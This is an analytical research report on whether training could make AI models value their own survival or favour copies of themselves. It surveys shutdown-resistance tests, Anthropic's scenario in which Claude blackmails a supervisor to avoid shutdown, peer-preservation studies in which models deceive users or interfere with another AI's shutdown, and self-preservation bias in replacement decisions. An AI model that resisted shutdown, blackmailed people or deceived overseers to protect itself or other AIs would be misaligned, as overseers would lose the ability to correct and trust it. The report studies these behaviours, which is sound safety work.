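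Developers have much finer control than breeders. No one could breed a dog to speak fluent English. In pretraining, a model gets a correction for every word it predicts, whereas natural selection depends only on which organisms survive and reproduce. The optimist in the dialogue argues that so many corrections leave much less room for strange aims, especially because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns when several would fit. I expect this advantage to be smaller when a model works for hours on a task and gets a single reward at the end.

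Christiano expects the method to fail eventually, though he thinks it could plausibly keep working until far beyond present human abilities if the smartest people who were still friendly ran the breeding programme carefully. The foxes didn't know that the hand with the food was a test, but a much more intelligent animal might work this out and behave tamely until it had left the farm. The breeders would also find it harder to judge its behaviour, just as a novice can't tell whether a chess champion is playing to win.

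For systems whose behaviour developers can still judge, the comparison with breeding therefore weakens the argument that developers can't foresee or correct what training produces. It gives much less reason for confidence about systems far more capable than their developers, which are the ones Yudkowsky and Soares worry about most.

### Copying human writing

Natural selection had no examples of finished humans to copy, but pretraining starts from an enormous record of what people have said and done. Suppose a shipwrecked sailor's diary breaks off at "I don't want to". A good predictor gives "die" a high probability for the same reason it gives "Paris" a high probability after "the capital of France is". If a chatbot later writes that it doesn't want to die, it may be continuing a familiar kind of text, even if nothing in its training favoured models that survived.

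A model that seems to care about itself may be imitating what people have written, protecting itself as a means to some other goal, or valuing survival for its own sake. Imitation can also explain apparent group loyalty, since people have written many stories in which robots take each other's side.

Yudkowsky and Soares list cases that they think fit a theory of "alien drives", including models that resorted to blackmail in tests, cheated on programming tasks or flattered their users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are all recognisably human, so they fit a theory of human drives better.

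Models' resemblance to people is good evidence that their behaviour isn't wholly alien, but it doesn't show what caused each behaviour. A model might cheat on a programming task because people cheat, or because a program that fooled the automatic check earned a reward in training, which would explain the cheating even if no human had ever cheated.

Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that language models are a noisy source of evidence about their own motives. Developers train models to say they are friendly, so such statements reveal little. Barnett and colleagues object that one could dismiss anyone's good behaviour this way. A coworker who brings in homemade biscuits might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

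That is a reasonable defence of judging models by what they do across many situations, but a weaker defence of believing what they say they feel. Colleagues share our biology, which gives us independent reason to think they mean roughly what we would mean. We don't have that reason when a model produces the same sentence. If a model's claim to be friendly is weak evidence because it learned to make such claims, its claim to fear death is weak evidence for the same reason.

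The explanations make different predictions. A model that is only imitating should express a fear of death when it plays a frightened sailor and stop expressing it when it plays a contented martyr. A model with a settled goal of surviving should tend to protect itself in both roles, at least when it has a real opportunity. Another test would be to remove writing about survival from the pretraining text, but this would be difficult because so much of what people write reflects a wish to stay alive.

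The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* finds imitation reassuring. If a model solves problems mainly by copying the steps people would take, adding a little reinforcement learning should be less dangerous than building all its abilities from reward. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model's text becomes less likely under its pretrained version, which keeps it close to human writing. The pessimist replies that the resulting model has been trained to seem good to people, so it would seem good whether or not it was. Imitation is also less reassuring when more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, since the model may then find methods that no human writer used.

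Even pure imitation can have real effects. A model that can only write text may play an AI resisting shutdown by writing a speech. If it can also run commands on the computer it operates from, playing the part convincingly could include copying its own files to another machine. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen this behavior if it happened to help with a task, and what began as imitation might become a goal the model pursues in any role.

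## What counts as the self of a trained network

A hungry dog wants food for one body, which has one brain and one life. When a model writes "I don't want anyone to shut me down", it is much less clear what "I" refers to, because the network has no body and thousands of copies of it may be running at once, each in a different conversation. We need to know what could count as a model's self before we ask whether training could make the model care about it.

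### What "I" could refer to

Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that share one root system. Each tree seems to be an individual, because cutting it down leaves the others standing. But the whole grove can also be counted as one organism, by some estimates the largest on Earth. Kulveit thinks neither count is uniquely right, and that individual AIs are just as hard to count.

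This table sets out his main candidates, along with the episode, because rewards arrive one episode at a time.

| What "I" might refer to | How long it lasts | What its survival would require |
|---|---|---|
| An instance, such as one conversation | Until the conversation ends | Continuing the conversation |
| An episode | Until the reward arrives | Putting off the end of the task |
| The weights | As long as a copy of the file exists | Storing the file, even if nobody runs it |
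| A model family with one name | Through many updates | Releasing new versions |
| The character the model plays | As long as some network can play it | Training any suitable network to play it |
| AIs in general | As long as there are AIs | Keeping some AIs running |

An instance and an episode often cover the same stretch of activity. But an instance that works for a week and receives a reward each day goes through seven episodes, and a model that hands parts of a task to copies of itself may use fifty instances in one episode.

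The character is the strangest candidate because it isn't tied to a particular network. Kulveit notes that the weights that play Claude, a polite assistant, could also play a sneaky character, whom he calls Fraud. With enough examples, developers could probably train a different network to play Claude fairly well. The closest human parallel he offers is the tulku, a Tibetan Buddhist lama whom others recognise in childhood as the reincarnation of an earlier one. People tell the child what he did in his previous life and introduce themselves as his old friends.

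Suppose a developer plans to replace a model with a newer one that has the same name and personality. A model that cared about its character would have no reason to object. One that cared about its weights might want the developer to keep the old file, and one that cared about its current conversation might only want to finish it. "The model wants to survive" could therefore mean several things, some of which would be little cause for worry.

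We can't tell which is right from the model's use of the word "I", because it can use the word when writing as a sailor, a squirrel or an assistant. Some chatbots from other companies have wrongly told users they were ChatGPT, probably because they were trained on text ChatGPT wrote.

Often there is more than one network to refer to. *How to Count AIs*, an article about legal responsibility for AIs' actions, notes that a "single" AI agent is often a group of instances based on several models. One reader of *The Pando Problem* compares such a system to an organisation whose members leave notes for each other.

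It is also unclear whether a self could survive further training. Carlsmith imagines a model helping its later, staple-loving self, which requires it to regard the later model as the same one even though the weights have changed. Another reader of Kulveit's post says an AI could believe that changing its weights kills it, or that it doesn't, since people's brains change all the time without killing them. Training usually gives a model no reason to adopt either view, because its rewards don't depend on which one it holds.

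### Weights as a genome and episodes as organisms

If training resembles evolution, the weights are the obvious counterpart of the genome. They persist across episodes, carry what training has produced so far, and have a copy in every instance. An episode is then like an organism, which acts for a while and does well or badly.

An organism has to live long enough to reproduce or to help its relatives do so, but training can reinforce an agent's behavior even if that instance never runs again. Suppose an agent fixes a program, shuts itself down and receives a high reward. The training algorithm can then make everything the agent did more likely, including shutting itself down.

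Failed episodes also affect the weights. When a model makes a disastrous mistake, it gets a low reward, and training makes the mistake less likely in every later copy. By contrast, a mouse eaten by an owl before breeding contributes nothing to the next generation.

AI training mostly lacks the pressure that gave animals their protective drives. A model may still learn to keep going during an episode if stopping early would lose reward, as in a video game that ends when the player's character dies. But that reward doesn't train it to pursue anything after the episode ends.

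An episode is in some ways more like a cell in a body than a whole organism. The cells of a body share a genome, and most of them leave no descendants outside that body. Skin cells die to form the skin's tough outer layer, and selection favours this because a cell's behaviour spreads according to how well the whole body reproduces. An AI developer can choose whether to judge an instance by its own results or by those of the whole group.

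### One episode's reward or every episode's

Suppose a model goes through many episodes, with rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, and that its actions in each episode affect only the reward for that episode. A model that cares only about the current episode makes R₁ as large as it can, then R₂, then R₃. A model that cares about all its episodes tries to maximise

R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + …

A model that wants its total reward across training to be high will make each reward as large as it can. A model that wants only its current reward to be high will behave identically and earn the same rewards, so training can't favour one goal over the other on the basis of reward. The same is true of a model that wants every AI to receive high rewards, if it can affect only its own.

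The goals lead to different behaviour once one episode can affect another. For example, an agent that repairs software might be able to leave notes in a shared folder. Taking the time to write a good note lowers its score in the current episode by 1 point, but saves the next agent enough work to gain 3 points. A model will write the note if its goal covers all its episodes, but not if its goal covers only the current one. If the developers empty the folder after every episode, they can't tell from training which goal the model has.

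### Two instances of the same model

The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose two instances of one model play the giving game once. An instance that gives loses 1 point of reward, and the other gains 3. The instances have the same weights, so each gives with the same probability, p, but their random choices are independent.

Training makes giving more likely if an instance receives more credit, on average, after giving than after keeping. This difference is the expected pressure on p from that instance's action. If p is ½, these four outcomes are equally likely:

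| This instance | The other instance | This instance's reward | Both rewards added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives | Gives | 2 | 4 |
| Gives | Keeps | −1 | 2 |
| Keeps | Gives | 3 | 2 |
| Keeps | Keeps | 0 | 0 |

If the algorithm credits each action only with the reward of the instance that took it, giving earns ½ on average and keeping earns 1½. The pressure is −1, so the model learns to keep. If the algorithm credits each action with the sum of both instances' rewards, giving earns 3 on average and keeping earns 1. The pressure is +2, so the model learns to give.

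These differences are the same for any p between 0 and 1, because the other instance is equally likely to give whatever this one does. More generally, suppose the algorithm credits an action with the instance's own reward plus a fraction h of the other's. The pressure is then

3h − 1

This is Hamilton's rule for the giving game, with h in place of relatedness. But the two instances are clones, so their relatedness is 1 whatever h is. Among animals, a gene for giving to clones spreads because the recipient also carries and passes on the gene. In training, the other instance's reward reinforces giving only if the developer's method of assigning credit includes it. Credit assignment therefore plays the role that relatedness plays in biology.

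Gradient descent does not favour giving when the algorithm credits an action only with the instance's own reward. The algorithm then treats the other instance as part of the surroundings, so it counts the 1 point an instance loses by giving but leaves out the 3 points the instance receives because the same weights make the other one give. Each instance would still do better with a higher p, since it expects to gain 3p from the other and lose p by giving, which makes 2p overall.

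Selection among whole sets of weights includes those points. The two instances have an expected total of 4p, which is 3.6 points if p is 0.9 and 0.4 if p is 0.1. A developer who trained both versions and kept the one with the higher total would keep the generous one, without working out which action had earned which reward.

Own-reward credit can also favour giving if the instances' choices are linked. Suppose the other instance copies this one's choice with probability q and otherwise chooses independently. The pressure to give is then 3q − 1, so the model learns to give if q is above 1/3. An instance that gives is more likely to receive, much as an animal that carries a gene for giving is more likely to have relatives that carry it.

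The calculation is about how the model would behave, not what it would come to care about. Still, it suggests how training could affect the copy test. A model that has learned to keep would probably take the 1 unit for itself, and one that has learned to give would probably leave the other copy the 2 units.

### An outer loop that resembled evolution

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied a similar problem with one agent at different times. The agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowered its current reward by ½ and raised its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperated received 0 at every step after the first, while one that always defected received −½.

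The researchers wanted the agent to consider only its current reward, so they credited each action with that reward alone. With the policy-gradient method that Carlsmith mentions, this almost always led to defection, because the credit included the loss of ½ but not the later gain of 1.

They then added a second process, population-based training, which resembled evolution. It ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. The rewards in the game stayed the same, but large populations with frequent replacements often learned to cooperate. A learner that switched from cooperating to defecting gained for one step but did worse than the cooperators after that.

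Cooperation appeared even when the researchers made replacements after every step, so that selection depended on only one step's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this resulted from a correlation between a learner's successive actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, so it tends to have a higher reward. They give a similar explanation for why Q-learning, without any selection, led to mostly cooperative play in 10 of 30 runs. That result depended on unusual starting conditions, and without them the agent always learned to defect.

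To remove the incentive to cooperate, the researchers moved the learners among many copies of the game, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to whichever learner arrived next. Cooperation fell to nearly the level found without selection, although it still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time with ten learners and a replacement after every step. Migration weakened altruism in Choi and Bowles's simulation for a similar reason.

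Moving the learners didn't help in a more realistic simulation, in which programs recommended news articles. Population-based training made the programs more accurate, but also made them change users' interests faster and further. A program can predict clicks more easily if it makes its users more predictable.

The agents in the prisoner's dilemma were too simple to show whether selection would make a model care about its future. Most had only one adjustable number, the probability of defecting. But they do show that changing the training method can reverse behaviour across time even when the rewards stay the same.

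An earlier paper, *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), describes a related contrast. Agents that learned by policy gradient failed to find lasting cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even under very favourable conditions, but a footnote notes that cooperation can reliably emerge among similar strategies under evolution.

AI developers also select among whole sets of weights when they train several versions of a model and release the best one. This selection is probably weak, because they choose among a few versions after each has gone through a vast number of gradient steps. It would matter more if they automated the process and repeated it often.

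### Changing whose reward counts

Other researchers have changed how rewards are credited to each agent. In one game from *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), two agents could each head for a nearby goal in the middle or a more distant goal of their own. Agents that learned from their own rewards both went for the middle goal, which only one could win, so each agent's expected reward was about half a point. Agents that could learn to share rewards did better. One began by giving its whole reward to the other, so neither had an incentive to race for the middle.

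Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each of 64 agents a different list of six invented genes. To each agent's reward they added its opponent's reward, multiplied by the share of genes the two had in common. The agents learned to cooperate when that share was greater than the cost of helping divided by the benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the added reward, all the agents defected even though their genes were unchanged, so the genes had affected their behavior only through the reward.

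Engineers can therefore choose what "relatedness" means. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes basing it on the agents' tasks and goals, and measuring fitness by success at those tasks instead of by number of offspring.

In the experiment closest to the calculation above, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had a language model play against itself in a game called Trust-and-Split (*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*). In each of ten rounds, two players divide 10 coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages, and then each asks for a number of coins.

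The pair does best if all the coins go to the player who values them more. That player then gets 100 points and the other gets nothing, an average of 50. If both ask for everything, they get 5 coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5.

A model called Qwen averaged 27.5 points after training on each player's own reward and 49.9, almost the maximum, after training on the sum of both players' rewards. Own-reward training also led to greedy play in models from two other families, Llama and Gemma. The players told each other the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins.

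These results agree with the −1 and +2 in the calculation and show that identical weights don't make copies cooperate. They also cast some doubt on an exercise Kulveit uses to argue that treating AIs as rival players can mislead us. He asks readers to hold a toothpick in each hand and make the hands fight. A real fight is hard because one brain controls both hands and knows what each is about to do. Two instances of a model share weights, but neither automatically has access to the other's input or plans. In this respect they are more like the identical armadillos, which don't feel each other's hunger.

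The cooperative model, trained on the sum of the rewards, did badly against the greedy one, averaging 17.5 points to the greedy model's 50.6. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which credits a player for the other's gains when the player has recently done better than expected and counts those gains against it when the player has done worse. This means that h in the calculation rises and falls with how well the game has been going for the player.

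The resulting model behaved much like a reciprocator. It averaged 41.6 points against itself and 26.2 against the greedy model, which averaged 30.0. But two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and the researchers couldn't get the method to work on a model called Olmo.

### When own rewards still lead to cooperation

Agents that share weights and learn from their own rewards sometimes cooperate. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, and each agent repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. One network chose every agent's moves and learned from each agent's own payoffs. When the agents made few random moves during training, cooperation stayed high even if the payoffs favoured defection, but it collapsed as random moves became more common.

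In the calculation, the instances meet once and have no information about each other. Weng and Lee's agents, however, could observe their neighbours' last moves, and the learning algorithm took later rewards into account. An agent could therefore gain by cooperating if its neighbours cooperated in response.

Sharing a network may also have helped the agents cooperate. The agents cooperated much less to begin with when Weng and Lee divided them among ten networks, though cooperation partly recovered at high levels of random play. This may be because agents with the same network tend to make the same move when they see the same thing, which would link their choices. Random moves would weaken that link. Weng and Lee instead argue that cooperation collapsed because a single network can't keep cooperative and uncooperative situations apart when so many agents are experimenting at once.

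The content of the reward matters too. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to play both sides of conversations between people with opposing goals, such as the buyer and seller of a car. Each side learned from its own score, yet the model became better at seeking compromises than the starting version. But each side's score already included some of the other side's interests. Another AI model scored each side on its relationships and on whether it followed social rules, as well as on whether it got what it wanted, so a seller who cheated the buyer could get a good price and still lose points.

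### Loyalty to copies or to teammates

When copies of a model work as a team, they may receive one reward for the whole project. A comment on *The Pando Problem* (the poster says Claude wrote the comment from his notes) suggests that this could teach each instance to act as "part of a larger agent". The habit might persist when developers later ask instances to check each other's work.

The calculation supports the idea that such training would encourage instances to help each other. It doesn't show that they would do so because they were copies. If all of a model's teammates in training are copies of itself, it could earn the same reward with any of these goals:

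- that copies of itself do well
- that its teammates do well, whoever they are
- that AIs do well
- that the project succeeds.

A model may learn a general habit of helping its teammates, like Waibel and colleagues' robots, which couldn't recognise their clones. That habit would extend to people and to models from other companies. Loyalty to its own copies is a more specific goal, which the model would learn only if training gave it some reason to distinguish them from other teammates.

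Copies might also cooperate without loyalty. Kulveit suggests that an AI could treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar AI will do. In the giving game, an AI might reason that both copies will give or both will keep, and give because 2 points are better than none. Training each instance on its own reward would tend to weaken this reasoning in a one-off game, because instances that kept would earn more on average than those that gave. Training on shared rewards would not weaken it, and a model could then apply the same reasoning to a copy whose work it was supposed to check.

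## What experiments show about the goals of trained models

A model might resist shutdown or protect another AI because training rewarded that behavior, because it is imitating human text, or because its task requires it. An experiment reveals something about the model's goals only if it can distinguish between these explanations. This is easiest with small game-playing agents, which are not trained on text and receive no instructions.

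### Proxies in games

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the enemies, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers checked whether the agents were heading for the wall at the end, but a habit of moving right explained the results better.

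Researchers also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. A follow-up paper, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), notes that an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out. Reaching the gem therefore shows a preference only if it happens more often than chance would predict. The 89 per cent result, from about a hundred trials, is well above the half expected by chance.

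In a third game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agents usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. This result is the most relevant to self-preservation because the agents kept pursuing something that had been useful only as a means.

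These proxies must have come from reward, since the agents had no human text to copy. But they were often easy to correct. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the CoinRun agents much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a method that taught an agent to go for the coin without any reward information from the new levels. Location was a harder proxy to correct in a maze with cheese, where Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agents stopped relying on its location.

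A developer can make such corrections only after noticing that two things always go together in training. The games also can't show whether a goal is indexical, because with only one agent collecting keys, "I have the keys" and "someone has the keys" amount to the same goal.

### Side effects in language models

Language models can also learn something narrower or broader than their trainers intended. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model on maths answers with the final answer in a box. On other subjects, the model boxed only 10.3 per cent of its answers. When each training response also stated that the model always boxed its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5 per cent. Adding a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes instead raised it to 62.5 per cent, and the researchers can't explain why.

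In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking training data that would produce one of eight unrelated behaviours, including resistance to shutdown. The search found 6,575 datasets that worked, each containing about 150 questions and answers. In a test with 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers who read the data predicted its side effect correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A leading language model was correct 86 per cent of the time.

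So a model could start resisting shutdown even if nobody rewarded survival and its training data seemed to be about something else. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers can't easily foresee what training will produce. The result doesn't show that ordinary training often has this effect, because Ye and colleagues were searching for datasets that had it. Their threshold was also low, since a dataset qualified if it clearly raised the rate of the behaviour and at least three of the model's test responses showed it.

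### Agents that can run out of energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents on a grid of 900 squares, in a simulation based on an older one called Sugarscape. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gained 50 when it found food. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. An agent that ran out of energy died. Masumori and Ikegami explained these rules to the agents but didn't give them an aim.

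In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models did so in 50 per cent, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attacks fell to 17 per cent of trials. One of the Gemini models stopped attacking, and the other attacked as often as before.

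Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's original attacks may have reflected a genuine survival instinct that the word "game" switched off. A creature that feared death might well relax if it learned it was only playing. But imitation would also explain the change, because the added sentence gives the model a different kind of story to continue.

The change may also be partly due to chance. The published averages and standard deviations fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o attacked in five of the six trials without the sentence and in one of the six with it. If the sentence made no difference, randomly dividing those six attacks between the two conditions would produce a gap at least this large about 8 per cent of the time.

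In another experiment, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when they had to cross poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. The instructions warned agents that they would die soon after stepping on the poison, so some may have avoided death for the sake of the task, because they didn't expect to reach the treasure alive.

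"Death" in this simulation also only removed a character from the grid and didn't affect the model's weights, so even a real wish to keep the character alive wouldn't show that the model cared about its weights. Masumori and Ikegami themselves attribute the behaviour to human writing.

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) offers a similar explanation for what models say about themselves. In its experiments, longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, apparently because the extra context made talk of survival a more natural continuation. Some test prompts strongly encourage such a story. The prompt in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tells a model to give both the superficial thoughts it would show users and its "true inner thoughts", which nobody will know. A model trained on many novels may make these two sets of thoughts differ, as a good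 novelist would.

### Whether models accept shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown and managed to answer later problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

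In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a Google DeepMind team investigated the reasons by running a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran 1,000 trials of each version and counted the model as complying only if it went straight to the step that would shut it down.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until partway through the problems | 7% |
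| In advance, to allow any shutdown | 84% |
| In advance, that shutdown took priority over the problems | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

The 7 per cent makes the model look more defiant than it was, because harmless actions such as trying to submit its answers early also counted as failures. In a third of the failures, the model considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compares the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. Many players would assume they were supposed to find a way round this.

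The last row of the table is the best evidence about final goals, because a model that valued survival for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist. Gemini never refused in 1,000 trials, so its true refusal rate in this situation was probably below 0.3 per cent. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in this version.

Critics of the DeepMind study reply that a model that obeys a clear instruction may still have its own reason to avoid shutdown. It may work out that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, but give the instruction more weight. The critics expect this reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. Their point about instrumental survival is fair, and the DeepMind team accepts that its clearer instructions might fail elsewhere. Palisade Research, which ran the original test, tried its own clearer wording and still saw some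 resistance. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade also saw some resistance in a later test with a robot, and argues that the large differences between companies' models suggest particular training choices are the cause.

The models' behavior in a study by Anthropic is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. In the study's best-known version, which Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails and learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to a result quoted in a comment on the DeepMind post, most models still used blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the emails said that their replacement would have the same goals.

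Even so, some models distrusted the claim about the replacement, and others argued that replacing them would hurt the company. Anthropic's researchers suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup. The scenario also resembled a thriller, with an affair and a threatened machine. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that in March 2026 Google DeepMind found almost no scheming for self-preservation when prompts didn't stress the importance of the assigned goal. This seems at odds with Anthropic's result, though the two teams may have used different models and wording.

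### The same decision from both sides

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing for an indexical goal in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave 23 models 1,000 decisions about whether a company should replace its AI system with one that scored slightly better. Each model faced every decision twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the replacement. The facts were the same both times, so a model with an impersonal goal should have given the same answer.

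Many models instead recommended keeping the current system when they were the current system, and replacing it when they were the replacement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 3.5 per cent of cases and a version of Grok 4 Fast in 77.7 per cent, and 13 of the 23 models did it in more than 40 per cent. A model that answered at random would favour itself in both roles a quarter of the time, but it would also recommend against itself in both roles a quarter of the time. Migliarini and colleagues found that this opposite pattern was extremely rare, so chance can't explain the results.

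The models' answers depended on which system they were told they were. But the same weights defended the old system in one conversation and the new one in the next, so the models were protecting the role the prompt gave them. They may have just been arguing for their assigned side, as a lawyer would. The researchers also asked models to judge as neutral outsiders, and these judgments mostly agreed with those of the replacement. This shows that the old system's role distorted the decision, but not whether the distortion came from self-concern or advocacy. A better control would be to ask a model to speak for a team that uses an old accounting program. If the model defended the program just as strongly, concern for its own survival would explain little of the distortion.

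In one variant of the experiment, the researchers described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one, and the rate for one Qwen model fell from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent. The model may have treated its successor as a continuation of itself. The drop may also reflect a sensible judgment that switching to a modified version of the same system is less risky.

### Favouring AI-written text

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested whether language models favour AI in general. The models chose between items such as products or academic papers, one described by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They mostly chose the item with the AI-written description. The researchers warn that companies using AI to make such choices could end up discriminating against people.

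A preference for AI-written text could hurt people whatever its cause, but it is weak evidence of loyalty. Training may have given models a taste for a certain style, through the text they learned to predict or the answers that earned them high ratings. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds no detectable preference in its data among models for their own text over other models' text. That is evidence against loyalty to oneself, but models loyal to all AIs would produce the same result. Researchers could separate taste from loyalty by switching the labels, so that a person's description was sometimes marked as the work of an AI. They could then test whether models chose by the label, which would suggest loyalty, or by the wording, which would suggest a taste for the style.

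Migliarini and colleagues found a narrower kind of favouritism when they told models which real products they were comparing. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by the newer Gemini 3 Pro in 89 per cent of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent, although Claude had the stronger results. The researchers can't tell whether this preference came from what the model had read about product families or from deliberate tuning by its developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, accepted replacement by almost any rival, including some with lower scores, so its very low rate of self-preservation may reflect excessive deference.

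### Protecting other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study led by the computer scientist Dawn Song, provides the most striking evidence of group loyalty. A model had to evaluate another AI or look after its files, and doing the job properly would lead to the other AI's shutdown. Nobody told the model to protect the other AI, and it only learned from documents how the two had worked together before. All eight models tested sometimes protected the other AI by deceiving the user or interfering with the shutdown.

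Kahn reports that in 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of an AI it had worked well with. Models also protected uncooperative AIs, but less often.

Usefulness for the task doesn't explain the behavior well, because protecting the other AI meant doing the assigned job badly, and Song says the prompts didn't stress the importance of any goal. Other explanations in the study include role-play, patterns in the training text, safety training that taught too broad an idea of harm, and a real motive to preserve other AIs. The safety training explanation fits Claude Haiku 4.5 well, since it openly refused to do anything that would lead to the shutdown, called it unethical and said that the other AI deserved an appeal.

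The stronger protection of cooperative partners looks more like human friendship than loyalty to other AIs. Flycatchers and people both favor those who have helped them, and a model could have learned this pattern from human writing. If so, it might also protect a human colleague from dismissal. Song told Kahn that her team hadn't yet tested this. That test would be the most informative next step, because a model that protected people just as often would show no special loyalty to AIs.

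Having a partner also made most models protect themselves more. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 1 per cent of trials when it was alone and 31 per cent when another AI was present. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it shut down, the other AI would "lose its partner". A purely self-directed drive wouldn't depend so heavily on whether another AI was present, so some of what looks like self-preservation in these trials may be concern for the other AI, or the model writing a story about such concern.

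### What a clean test would need

All these studies tested finished models, whose training combined human text with many kinds of reward. Researchers would have to control the training themselves to find out what reward contributes.

De la Fuente and Conmy did part of this by training a small model on conversations in which an assistant argued for its own continued operation. One version of the conversations made the assistant's reasons for wanting to continue especially explicit, and another replaced them with ordinary practical reasons for keeping it. They then tested the models in 36 new situations involving shutdown or replacement, and a separate model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation.

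The version with the most explicit reasons had the strongest effect. In one conversation, a model trained on this version played a university help-desk assistant, and a user repeatedly asked it for a short note about an incident. The model kept recommending that the university leave it running while accounts moved to a new system, and it received a score of 8 for this.

So training on examples can produce self-preservation that spreads to new situations. But the model learned by copying answers, not by receiving reward for surviving, and even the version with practical reasons recommended keeping the assistant. A cleaner experiment would start with identical copies of one model and give them the same tasks, the same text and the same number of shutdown requests. The groups would differ only in what earned extra reward:

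| Group | What earns extra reward |
|---|---|
| Task only | Nothing |
| Survival | The model is still running when the episode ends |
| Lamp | A simulated lamp is still lit when the episode ends |
| Copies | Another instance of the same model succeeds |
| Other partners | A different model or a person succeeds |

After training, the researchers would stop giving rewards and offer each group chances to avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. In some, the task would already be finished or an equally good replacement would be ready, so surviving would serve no purpose. In others, the researchers would vary whether the shutdown ended a conversation, deleted the weights or retired a character.

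If the task-only group resisted as often as the survival group, the extra reward wouldn't be the cause, and a likely cause would be human text. If the survival group resisted more, even where surviving had no use, that would be evidence that reward had made survival a final goal. If models in the survival group learned to protect themselves much more readily than models in the lamp group learned to protect a lamp, they probably already had some leaning towards self-preservation from pretraining.

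Researchers would need to give the copies group a choice between helping a copy, a different model and a person, and sometimes switch the labels. If the group helped all three equally, it would have learned to be a good teammate rather than loyal to copies.

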